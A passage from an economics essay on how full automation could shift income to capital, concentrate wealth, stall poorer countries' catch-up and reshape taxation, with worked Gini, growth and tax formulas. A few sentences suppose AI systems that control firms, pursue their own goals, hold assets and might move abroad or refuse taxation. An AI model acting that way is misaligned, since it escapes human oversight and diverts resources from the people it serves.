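u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much well-being as human services, and people can live well without any human services. But if the quantity of human services stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods rises from 1 to 5 to 10, labor's share rises from 9% to 52% to 99%. This happens because people end up with so many machine-made goods that they would rather spend their money on one more human service, such as a concert.

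Trammell nevertheless expects labor's share to approach zero, partly because K wouldn't remain a single kind of good. New machine-made products would keep competing with human services for people's money. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other companies kept inventing alternatives.

Human services also take up the customer's time. A person who can choose among extraordinary machine-made experiences may not want to spend an evening at an ordinary concert, even a free one. Some machine-made goods may also stay valuable however many there are. Armies and advertisers want more than their rivals have, and people may always want to pay for extra years of life.

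The historical evidence moderately favors Trammell's view. Joachim Hubmer found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, which should have raised labor's share of income as the country grew richer. That share fell anyway because new technology kept creating uses for capital. But nobody has seen what people buy when machines can make everything else, and Trammell accepts that people may never pay as much to watch robots play football as they do to watch humans.

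Human performance is a small part of the economy today. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of US GDP, so these jobs would have to expand enormously to replace other wages.

A projection can treat services performed by people as a separate share of spending. Suppose that share is 10%, all of it goes to wages, and machines do everything else. If labor's share was initially 60% and output grows tenfold, total wages rise from 60% of the original GDP to 100% of it. The average worker then earns two thirds more, but the typical worker could still earn less if a few famous performers receive most of the money.

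## Dividing capital income among owners

How much a higher capital share affects inequality between households depends on who owns the capital. Concentrated ownership of an asset matters only if the asset brings in a lot of income. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that two private companies produce 60–80% of America's carrots, but this has almost no effect on inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy.

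### How the capital share affects inequality

Economists usually summarize inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average amount. Suppose one person in a group of ten has $100 and the rest have nothing. If we pick two people at random, allowing the same person twice, the chance of a $100 gap is 18%, so the average gap is $18. The average amount is $10, so the Gini coefficient is 18/20, or 0.9.

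If people rank in the same order by wages and by capital income, the coefficient for total income is a weighted average:

income Gini = labor share × wage Gini + capital share × capital Gini

With an invented wage Gini of 0.4, this gives:

| Gini for capital income | Capital share 33% | Capital share 90% | Capital share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
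| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In the top row, people own capital more equally than they earn wages, so a higher capital share reduces inequality. Using the capital share itself to measure inequality is therefore a mistake. Albrecht does this to keep his analysis simple, though he calls it a big assumption.

### Who owns American capital

The United States is close to the lower rows. The richest 1% of households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share in Federal Reserve records that begin in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3% (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The top 1% held 22.5% in 1990. The top 0.1%, about 137,000 households, own about 15% of all wealth, an average of more than $200 million each, and only 10% of them get most of their income from wages (Mint, *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich*).

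Concentration has also fallen in the past. Piketty, using different methods, estimated the top 1%'s share at nearly half in 1928 and 1929, before several decades of decline. He attributed the recent rise to government policies, saying "there's nothing natural about this" in The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%*.

Ownership of companies is more concentrated than wealth as a whole. Trammell and Patel give these shares of stock held by American households in 2023:

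- The wealthiest 1% owned 54%.
- The next 9% owned 39%.
- The next 40% owned 6%.
- The bottom half owned 1%.

If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. The true figure must be at least that high, because averaging within groups can only understate inequality. Trammell and Patel think it is well over 0.9, mainly because ownership within the top 1% is also very unequal. In late 2025 the top 1% held $28.3 trillion of stocks and mutual funds (FRED, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026), of which the top 0.1% held $13.3 trillion (FRED, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026). But allowing for this split raises the coefficient only from 0.901 to 0.903. Because the Gini coefficient is not very sensitive to inequality at the very top, a projection should also report the shares of the top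 1% and 0.1%.

These figures are a better guide to company ownership in general than to ownership of the stock market, because "corporate equities" in the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* include shares in private corporations as well as public ones.

### The one-time jump

The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (Trammell and Patel's essay originally gave 0.83 for wealth, but Trammell corrected it after the source went offline.) If every kind of capital earned the same return, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. This one-time increase would come from replacing fairly equal labor income with unequal capital income, and would occur even if nobody saved more or invested better than anyone else.

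Trammell and Patel expect a bigger jump because factories, chips and robots would earn much more than before, while ordinary houses might not. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. If company capital earned ten times as much and housing earned the same, a household with a $200,000 home and $20,000 of shares would have 1.8 times its old capital income, counting the value of living in the home. A household with a $1 million home and $9 million of shares would have 9.1 times its old capital income.

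Land could become very valuable if people covered it with solar panels and robot factories, but most homeowners own little of it. The median US house price, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel argue that homebuyers mostly pay for either the building, which robots could replace cheaply, or the chance to live near other people, which would matter less once nobody commuted to work. I find the point about location less convincing than the one about buildings, because people also live near others for company, and well-liked neighborhoods are among the few things robots cannot make more of.

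Recent history does not support the idea that homeowners fall behind. Since 2019, the bottom half's wealth has grown by a larger percentage than any other group's, according to Mint, partly because of rising house prices and government aid during the pandemic. But this growth happened without full automation and started from a very low base. The bottom half have about $4 trillion, whereas the top 0.1% gained $14.5 trillion over the same period, about $10 trillion of it from stocks and mutual funds.

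If capital were owned as unequally as stocks are, the income Gini could settle at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### How fortunes keep pulling apart

Inequality would stay at that level if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and never lost their wealth. If saving rates or returns differ, it keeps rising. A household that lives on capital income increases its wealth each year by

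fraction of income reinvested × return

Take two households that each start with $100,000 and pay no tax. The first earns 40% a year and reinvests 75% of it, so its wealth grows by 30% a year. The second does slightly worse in one or both respects:

| Second household | Growth of its wealth | First household's lead after 30 years | Lead after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvests 70% | 28% | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
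| Earns 36% | 27% | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |
| Both | 25.2% | 3.1 times | 6.6 times |

The same differences matter much less when returns are low. If the first household earned 5% and the second 4.5%, with the same saving rates as in the last row, the first would be only 1.2 times as rich after 30 years. Today, wealth gaps are also limited because machines still need workers, so adding capital lowers returns and raises wages. Full automation would remove most of this effect.

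The rich tend to save more than the poor. Trammell and Patel's argument doesn't depend on why this is so, or on whether it will continue. As long as some people persistently save more than others, those people will eventually be among the richest.

Attitudes to risk have a similar effect. Suppose an investment is equally likely to rise by 80% or fall by 50% each year. It gains 15% a year on average, but someone who puts everything into it loses 10% over one good year and one bad one (1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9). Someone who keeps half in cash each year gains 5% over the same two years. The Kelly rule gives the share of wealth to invest for the fastest long-run growth. If people have the same investment opportunities and saving rates, those who follow something close to this rule eventually own almost everything.

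A common objection is that the division of capital income would not matter much. In the last row of the table, the second household's wealth grows from $100,000 to $85 million in 30 years, and its yearly spending from about $11,000 to $9 million. Technology analyst Ben Thompson asks in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* why people should care who owns the robots if every material want is met. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Dos Capital* that he would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now, plus an end to aging, even if other people owned galaxies.

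This is a good answer for anyone who starts with some capital, but about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so they have no capital to grow at 30%. They would depend on wages, which could rise or fall, or on other people's money. Zvi accepts this and says people without capital would need government support or charity to survive. Relative wealth also decides who gets things that robots cannot copy, such as a house on a particular beach, and very large fortunes can buy political influence. Thompson thinks happiness depends largely on how people compare with others, which weakens his argument that abundance would be enough.

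### Returns that small investors cannot get

In the two-household example, earning 36% instead of 40% reduces a household's wealth more than saving 70% instead of 75%. This gap in returns is plausible because large investors can spread the fixed costs of research and advice over more money. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. Even if everyone used AI advisers, a billionaire could spend more on computing power for them.

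Another advantage is access to private companies. Some small companies grow very fast by taking customers from established firms, and most are private while they do, so the gains go to founders, early employees and the large investors they let in. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today, according to Trammell and Patel.

They attribute most of the increase to intangible assets such as software and designs. Outsiders find these hard to value, and a company that explained its technology to the public would help its competitors. Large investors can examine the company privately, so they are willing to pay more than small investors would. Extreme inequality could also make companies less interested in selling shares to the public, because a listing would raise little extra money if a few people owned almost everything.

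Small investors still have some access to private companies. They can own part of one through a public company, as Microsoft's shareholders own part of OpenAI, and AI might make it cheaper to value companies or pool small savings. Private companies can also go public. Trammell and Patel gave Elon Musk's xAI as an example of an investment open to the sultan of Oman but not to an ordinary retirement account. Since June 2026, anyone has been able to buy shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, The Spokesman-Review reports. But people who owned shares before the listing had already made enormous gains, and Musk became the world's first trillionaire.

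AI companies may not earn most of the profits. Railroads enriched the people who shipped goods more than the railroad owners. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) describes one scenario in which competition makes AI a cheap commodity and another in which a few companies dominate because the best AI helps them build even better AI. The gap between public and private returns would probably be much larger in the second scenario.

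The wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% has grown 68% (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). A boom in public stocks explains much of this, so it is only weak evidence that private investments earn more than public ones. A projection should treat the difference in returns as an assumption and try several values, including zero.

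### Automation and returns to wealth so far

Automation can make wealth more concentrated even when everyone earns the same return. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, built a model in which each household has a small chance p every year of losing its whole fortune and starting again with only its wages. The loss could represent a bad investment, a spending spree or a death without an heir. The return on wealth is

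r = ρ + p · η · α

where α is capital's share of income after depreciation, ρ is the rate at which households discount the future (including the risk of loss), and η again measures how quickly they value extra consumption less. Automation raises α and therefore r. In simpler models, people would save more until the return fell back to its old level, but here the losses keep capital scarce enough for the increase to last.

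Between losses, a fortune grows at (r − ρ)/η, which equals p · α, where p is the rate at which families lose their fortunes. If p is 3% a year, a fortune grows by 1% a year when α is one third and by 2.7% when α is 90%. A few families go a very long time without a loss and become extremely rich. Inequality at the top depends on the growth rate of fortunes divided by p, which equals α. If the whole distribution followed this pattern, the top 1% would receive a fraction 0.01¹⁻ᵅ of the total, or 63% when α is 90%.

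The simple version understates top inequality, putting this measure at about 0.2, compared with roughly 0.7 in US data. Moll and colleagues therefore added investment risk and other features, and calculated that automating routine jobs since 1980 raised the measure from 0.54 to 0.65. Under the same formula, that would raise the top 1%'s share of income from 12% to 20%. This rise is about three quarters of the one that Piketty and his coauthors measured.

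I would treat three quarters as an upper estimate, because the calculation attributes the whole fall in labor's share of income since 1980 to automation. The evidence on returns is more direct. By their estimates, investors' overall return on wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980, even though interest rates on government bonds have fallen. Low bond yields therefore don't prove that wealth is earning little.

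Moll and colleagues also found that the one-time effect of shifting income from wages to capital has been small so far. This is consistent with Trammell and Patel, because in the middle row of the first table, raising the capital share from 33% to 40% would increase the income Gini by only about 0.02, while raising it to 100% would increase it by 0.23.

An International Monetary Fund working paper applied the same model to AI in Britain. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, found that AI could do a large share of the tasks of about 60% of workers near the top of the income distribution (the 90th percentile) but of only 15% near the bottom (the 10th). The high earners also own more shares and other assets that would gain from higher returns. Here is how the Gini coefficients change in the model, in hundredths:

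| Technology | Wages | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation of routine jobs | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |

AI narrows the wage gap by taking over work from well-paid people, but those people and other shareholders make up for it through their investments. If AI also makes high earners more productive at their remaining tasks, wage inequality falls less or not at all. When companies can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more because replacing expensive workers saves more money, and wealth inequality rises further.

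Rockall and colleagues assume that AI spreads about as widely as earlier automation did, so their results best fit the early years of a projection. Their household data leave out the self-employed and entrepreneurs, which makes the paper a poor guide to the richest households. Under full automation, the effect on wages would matter less and less because wages would be a shrinking share of income.

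### Founders, heirs and lost fortunes

New fortunes regularly overtake old ones today. A founder such as Musk can begin with little capital and end up far richer than people who inherited fortunes, because starting a company takes skill and work that money alone cannot supply. Founders' fortunes increase inequality within each generation, but they also stop old investors from collecting all the gains. Trammell and Patel expect this turnover to end once AI systems can be the entrepreneurs, because whoever already owns those systems will own the new companies too.

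Starting again after a loss would also become harder. In Moll and colleagues' model, a family that loses everything still has its wages and can start saving again. If wages were tiny compared with capital income, the family could save but never catch up, because everyone else's wealth would be growing just as fast from a much higher starting point. Young people would face the same problem. Today they acquire capital as they age by saving part of their wages, but in an automated economy their position would depend mostly on how much their parents had, how many children shared it and how early the parents passed it on.

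Wealthy families could make losses rarer as well. Trusts already prevent heirs from spending a fortune quickly, and AI trustees might be stricter. US foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 40% a year could still grow by about 35%.

These conclusions depend on laws lasting for generations. Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI this powerful under the property laws of 2025, and expects ideas about property to change as goods become abundant. Zvi agrees that inequality would grow without limit if Trammell and Patel's assumptions held, calling it "basic math", but he thinks their argument also needs several unstated assumptions that are unlikely to hold. People would have to remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly among much smarter machines, and keep their property however much it grew.

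The same reinvestment formula supports his doubt about who the owners would be. If the law let AI systems own assets, one that earned 40% and spent nothing would be nine times as rich after 30 years as the first household in the example, starting from the same wealth. People's share of wealth could shrink even if no one took anything from them. Trammell and Patel's essay doesn't deal with this possibility. Their argument is most useful for showing what happens if today's property rules survive and governments do little to redistribute, but they give no reason to expect either. A projection of more than a few decades needs to state both assumptions.

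### Why poorer countries could stop catching up

The world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. They have many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods can raise output quickly. If one country's income is 20 times another's, and the poorer country grows by 6% a year while the richer one grows by 2%, the gap closes in about 78 years.

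Full automation would remove this advantage, as Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021. In an AK economy, having more workers doesn't speed up growth. Suppose one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both grow by 30% a year. After 30 years both are 2,620 times as rich, and the first still has 20 times as much capital per person as the second. Countries would roughly keep the ranking they had when automation arrived.

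Foreign investors could still build robot factories in the poorer country. This would raise its GDP, but the profits would belong to the investors, so national income would rise much less. Projecting living standards in developing countries therefore requires data on who owns the capital there, as well as on output.

Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states partly because of the energy supplies there. But owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil field in the world, they would receive only about that 5% until resources became much scarcer.

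A poorer country could still partly catch up if its robots started out less productive and it later adopted better designs, or if it saved more than rich countries did. In the example, reinvesting enough to grow by 33% a year instead of 30% would close the 20-to-1 gap in about 131 years.

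## Estimating what governments could collect in taxes

Governments can use taxes to spread income from capital more evenly than capital is owned, but most now rely heavily on taxing people's work. If income shifts from wages to capital, multiplying future GDP by today's ratio of taxes to GDP will therefore overstate revenue. A forecaster has to estimate what share of GDP each tax falls on, and then how much of that share a government could collect.

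### Today's tax base

Taxes in OECD countries averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, ranging from 18.3% in Mexico to 45.2% in Denmark (OECD, 2025). The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* shows that in 2023, social security contributions supplied 25.5% of tax revenue, personal income tax 23.7% and value-added tax just over a fifth. In the United States, about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026).

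The European Union reports that labor taxes made up 51.5% of tax revenue in 2024, consumption taxes 26.8% and capital taxes 21.6% (The Brussels Times' *EU tax revenue hits €7.1 trillion as labour taxes drive growth* (2026)). Total revenue was 39.4% of GDP, so labor taxes came to about 20% of GDP. If workers receive 60% of GDP, the average tax rate on labor income is about 34%. At that rate, labor taxes would bring in 15% of GDP if labor's share fell to 45%, and 3.4% if it fell to 10%.

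In the most extreme case that Korinek, Jones and colleagues modeled for Anthropic in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), labor's share of income falls to about 45% in 2030. Capital's share rises from 40% to 54.8% (Mathrubhumi), and GDP is 32% larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Total wages would be almost unchanged, because 45.2% of the larger GDP is about 60% of the original GDP, which was labor's share before. Labor taxes would then raise about as much money as before, in an economy a third larger with unemployment near 12%.

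Capital taxes would make up only part of the difference, because governments usually tax capital more lightly. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the US federal rate on new capital income from AI:

1. New investments that only just repay their investors face a tax rate of about 10%.
2. Existing assets and unusually high profits face about 28%, from a 21% corporate tax and an effective 9% tax on capital gains.
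3. If half the income is of each kind, the average is 19%. Allowing for evasion lowers it to 15%.

The richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9% in tax on all their income. In a scenario where AI makes GDP 35% larger after 30 years and all the gains go to capital, federal debt ends up lower by 49% of GDP than it would otherwise be. If the same households received the gains as a mixture of wages and capital income, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP.

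Much of this improvement comes from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. In a milder scenario, Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 of the 39 percentage points of debt reduction to this slower growth, and only 2 to higher revenue relative to GDP. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, so they would fall behind wages. Voters might not accept this, and forecasters should state when their projections depend on it.

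### The ceiling on labor taxes

Could governments simply tax wages more? Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a labor tax can raise. Capital's share of income is α, and ε measures how strongly people respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10% cut in take-home pay per hour reduces work by about 5%. The ceiling follows in four steps:

1. Workers earn a fraction 1 − α of output, so a tax at rate τ takes τ(1 − α) of output.
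2. The tax makes people work less. Hours are proportional to (1 − τ)^ε.
3. Output falls by a smaller proportion because the machines are still there. It is proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)).
4. Revenue is therefore proportional to τ(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)), which is highest when τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Putting this rate into the first step gives

maximum labor-tax revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

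With ε at 0.5, the results are:

| Capital share α | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output | Revenue as a share of output without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 75% | 50% | 31% |
| 54.8% | 82% | 37% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The last column is lower because these tax rates shrink the economy. When α is one third, a 75% tax reduces output by 37%, so half of the remaining output is 31% of what people could have produced.

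The value of ε matters much less as capital's share rises. Doubling it to 1 lowers the ceiling from 50% to 40% when α is one third, but only from 9.5% to 9.1% when α is 90%, because workers' small share of total income is then the main limit.

The formula also assumes the capital stock stays constant. If investors eventually reduce capital in proportion to the fall in hours worked, the ceiling becomes (1 − α)/(1 + ε), which is 44%, 30% and 6.7% for the first three rows. Both versions give upper limits, since no government is likely to choose a tax rate of 82%.

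Even if governments could collect at most 9.5% of GDP in taxes, that could still be a lot of money. If output had grown tenfold, it would equal 95% of GDP before the growth, though land and human care might cost much more by then.

### Why consumption taxes take over

A consumption tax reaches people who live on capital as well as those who live on wages. It also treats someone who spends today in the same way as someone who saves first. Suppose a person has $100 and can either spend it now or invest it for ten years. This is what they can buy:

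| | Spend now | Spend after ten years at 5% | Spend after ten years at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $163 | $2,893 |
| Consumption tax taking 20% of spending | $80 | $130 | $2,314 |
| Tax of 20% on capital income | $100 | $148 | $1,606 |

The consumption tax takes 20% in all three cases. The capital income tax takes nothing from the person who spends now, 9% from the saver who earns 5% and 44% from the saver who earns 40%. Capital income taxes therefore discourage saving much more when growth is fast.

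Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. If shops add a tax of t to the price, the equivalent rate is t/(1 + t), so adding 25% to prices is equivalent to taking 20% of wages and existing wealth. The tax on existing wealth doesn't discourage people from acquiring it, as long as they didn't expect the tax. The tax on wages still discourages work, but this matters less as labor's share of output falls.

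To replace all of today's US taxes, which raise about a quarter of GDP, consumption being about two thirds of income, the rate would be

0.25 / (2/3) = 37.5%

Shops would add the tax to their prices, so it would make up 27% of what customers pay. People could on average buy as much as before, because they would no longer pay other taxes. The calculation is a useful guide to size, but the rate depends on how much people consume. In the robot economy where people reinvest 69% of output and consume only 31%, raising the same revenue would require a rate of 81% on pre-tax prices. If consumption fell to 10% of output, the rate would be 250%.

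High rates could also make incomes much more equal if the government gave everyone the same cash payment. Suppose two people live entirely on capital, and without taxes one would consume 90 units and the other 10:

| Tax added to prices | Richer person consumes | Poorer person consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 79 | 21 |
| 100% | 70 | 30 |
| 900% | 54 | 46 |

In Korinek and Lockwood's model without labor, even an enormous consumption tax doesn't slow growth. In practice, people would avoid the tax by buying on the black market, underreporting their purchases or doing more for themselves at home. The harm from such behavior grows roughly with the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples it. Governments could set higher rates on things that are easy to monitor, such as digital services. They could also make the tax progressive by charging rising rates on each person's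 income minus their net saving.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, expects a much easier change. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes, and US tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl also thinks abundance would keep the necessary rates low, which is plausible if public spending grows more slowly than the economy. If consumption rose tenfold and public spending only doubled, the 37.5% rate would fall to 7.5%. The rate would not fall if voters wanted public spending to keep up with GDP.

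### Normal returns and economic rents

Some capital taxes need not discourage investment. Suppose investors will build a $100 million data center only if they expect to earn at least 10% a year. The first $10 million of annual profit is the normal return. If the owners earn $25 million because they have no competitors, the other $15 million is economic rent. A government could take 90% of the rent, and the data center would still be worth building. But a 50% tax on all profit would stop investors from building a data center that they expected to earn only $10 million a year.

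A cash-flow tax is one way to separate the two. Companies deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. With a 50% tax, the government in effect pays half of the $100 million and later takes half of the proceeds. If the project returns $110 million after a year, the investors have put in $50 million and received $55 million, so they still earn 10%. If it returns $125 million, the extra $15 million is rent, and the government gets half of it.

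This works only if the government also shares losses by paying companies that fail, which few governments want to do. High profits may also be a reward for risk. Suppose ten startups each invest $10 million. Nine lose everything and one ends up with $110 million. The winner's profit looks like an enormous rent, but the ten together have earned only 10%. A heavy tax on the winner would leave investors with too little to fund the next ten.

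Rents are safer to tax when they come from things nobody can make more of, such as unimproved land, radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and perhaps unique datasets. But the supply of a resource that seems fixed may depend on investment. Companies find more rare earth deposits, for instance, when they have a reason to look for them.

Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the income those resources earn, which is about 5% of world income. Even a 100% tax would therefore replace only a fifth of current US revenue. Taxes on urban land can raise more today because whole cities cannot easily move, but businesses would have less reason to stay near people after full automation. Resource taxes would become more important if land and energy grew scarce relative to machines.

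Nobody has a comparable figure for AI companies' future monopoly profits, which would depend on how strongly the companies compete. Korinek and Lockwood find that when tax authorities cannot tell rents from normal returns, a higher tax on both is justified if rents make up a larger share of the total.

### Taxes on compute, tokens and robots

Proposals to tax AI itself are easier to judge once we know whether the tax would fall on equipment or on something people consume. AI companies often charge by the token, which is a small piece of text that an AI system reads or writes.

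| Tax | What it falls on | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or digital services sold to households | Consumption | While people are the main consumers |
| Robot services sold to households, such as cleaning | Consumption | While people are the main consumers |
| Computing hardware | Productive capital | Mainly once AI systems keep most output for themselves |
| Owning or operating robots | Productive capital | Mainly once AI systems keep most output for themselves |

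The same token can be consumption when a household uses it to plan a holiday and an input when an engineer uses it to design a factory. Taxing the input makes the factory more expensive. Taxes on inputs also accumulate. A 10% tax at each of three stages of production adds 33% to the final price if every company passes it on. Value-added taxes avoid this by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their inputs.

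The argument against taxing inputs comes from a 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that governments should leave production undistorted if they have good enough taxes on consumers. The argument is weaker when those taxes work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a robot tax can then help workers by encouraging companies to develop technology that makes people more productive. The tax would stop helping workers in this way once machines could do nearly everything more cheaply than people.

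AI companies would benefit if governments followed the advice against compute taxes. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, although the company had no say in his work with Lockwood. Anthropic doesn't rule out such taxes. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) listed taxes on tokens, compute or revenue as possible new sources of money, along with higher capital gains taxes and broad consumption taxes, but did not endorse any of them or suggest a rate.

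### When AI firms reinvest almost everything

A consumption tax raises little if people consume very little of what the economy makes. This could happen if a few owners already had everything they wanted and their companies put nearly all profits into more machines. It could also happen if AI systems controlled the companies and pursued goals of their own. A cash-flow tax would also raise little, because a firm that reinvested all its income could deduct all of it.

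Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking more now leaves a smaller tree for later. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital, and people live entirely on the tax it pays. Each dollar of capital at the start of a year becomes G dollars by the end, counting the original dollar and its return, minus what the AI spends on its own purposes. The government takes a fraction τ of this total, and the rest becomes next year's capital.

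To find the best rate, we need to know how people value the future. Let β be the value today of well-being one year from now, usually about 0.96, and suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The optimal tax follows in three steps:

1. In year t, people consume τG · [(1 − τ)G]ᵗ for every dollar of initial capital. A higher τ raises the first factor but reduces the second one every year.
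2. Taking logarithms, weighting each year by βᵗ and adding up all the years leaves two terms that depend on the tax rate: ln(τ)/(1 − β) and β · ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².
3. Their sum is highest when (1 − τ)(1 − β) = βτ, which gives

τ = 1 − β

With a discount factor (β) of 0.96, the optimal tax is 4%. More patient people would choose a lower rate and let the capital grow. A nonprofit that ran AI for everyone's benefit would follow the same rule when deciding how much to pay out.

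The 4% tax applies to the capital plus the profit, not just the profit. If $100 of capital becomes $120, the tax is 4% of $120, or $4.80, which is 24% of the $20 profit. The tax must also apply to profits that the company reinvests, unlike today's corporate taxes, which allow generous deductions.

The optimal rate depends heavily on η, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. The 4% result assumes that η is 1. Korinek and Lockwood's alternative case has η at 2, for which their formula simplifies to

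τ = 1 − √(β/G)

With G at 1.2, this is about 11%, or 63% of profit. People consume more at first than they would under the 4% tax, but their consumption grows by 7% a year instead of 15%. After about 14 years, they would be consuming more under the 4% tax.

Very fast growth makes the difference larger. In the robot economy with A = 1 and 10% annual wear, G is 1.9 if the AI spends nothing on itself:

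| | Tax on capital and its return | Revenue as a share of GDP | Growth of capital after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 4% | 7.6% | 82% |
| η = 2 | 29% | 55% | 35% |

A forecaster who used the 4% rate without considering η could therefore be wrong about the public share by a factor of seven. Both rates also assume constant returns to capital, a fixed tax rate, and an AI entity that cannot move abroad or refuse to pay. The government cannot collect what the AI itself spends, and that spending does not benefit people.

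Weinzierl asks why such an AI would let people tax it. He would be more comfortable with taxing capital if people still controlled the AI, but doubts that taxation would mean much if they didn't. The model is therefore most useful for companies that people still control but whose owners consume very little.

Evidence is mixed on how well today's taxes reach such owners. Boll, Saez and Zucman, cited by Dynan and colleagues, estimate that California's billionaires paid individual income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth a year from 2023 to 2025. Liscow argues that existing taxes reach about 60% of the economic income of the top 0.1%, which includes gains on assets they haven't sold. He proposes raising rates within the present system and taxing gains that now go untaxed when people inherit assets.

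### A global tax on capital

Trammell and Patel go further than Korinek and Lockwood and recommend a high, progressive global tax on capital. They call this essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In a note added to the essay in January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid back equally to everyone, would be more efficient in an AK economy. It could also equalize what people have left to spend, but it would not stop wealth from becoming more concentrated, because large investors can earn higher returns.

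If a flat consumption tax leaves the two households' saving unchanged, after 30 years the one whose wealth grows by 30% a year is still 3.1 times as rich as the one whose wealth grows by 25.2%. An annual tax of 3.7% on the first household's wealth would reduce its growth to 25.2% and keep the gap from widening. Trammell and Patel want to spread ownership partly because they think it gives people political power that cash payments don't.

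They admit the tax would slow growth. They would tax large inheritances at particularly high rates and subsidize small ones, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves. They say about half of inherited wealth is money people had expected to live long enough to use. Another option is to make rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year.

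Albrecht replies that a capital tax would hurt workers during the long period when production still needs them. Savers require a certain return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that level, they save less until machines become scarce enough to raise it again, and having fewer machines lowers wages.

Suppose capital's share of income, α, is one third and the government takes 20% of capital income. Ignoring depreciation, the return before tax has to rise by 25% to leave investors with the same return after tax, so the capital stock shrinks by 28%. Wages fall by 11%. Workers lose 7% of the original output, but the tax raises only 6% of it, so they would be worse off even if they received all the revenue. Even if a worldwide agreement stopped investors from moving their money, they could still save less.

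Once machines can replace people perfectly, a tax on capital no longer lowers wages by reducing the number of machines. In the robot economy, a 20% tax on capital income lowers the return from 90% to 72%. With impatience at 2% and η at 1.5, growth falls from 59% to 47%, and output after ten years is less than half of what it would have been without the tax. The tax initially raises 18% of GDP, and people without capital could live on this revenue.

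Albrecht's objection is therefore strong for the transition but much weaker for the endpoint that Trammell and Patel describe. It is also a reason to use consumption or land taxes first, which he mentions as alternatives. Those taxes would do little to change the concentration of ownership, so the choice depends on whether the aim is to pay for public spending or to limit private wealth.

In a response to Korinek and Lockwood, Weinzierl defends capital taxes on different grounds. Contrary to standard theory, most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits. He thinks they do this partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate, and he expects this motive to become stronger if the owners of AI grow very rich. This benefit is hard to put into a formula, but a model that leaves it out may lead economists to recommend taxes that voters would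 not tolerate.

### Capital flight

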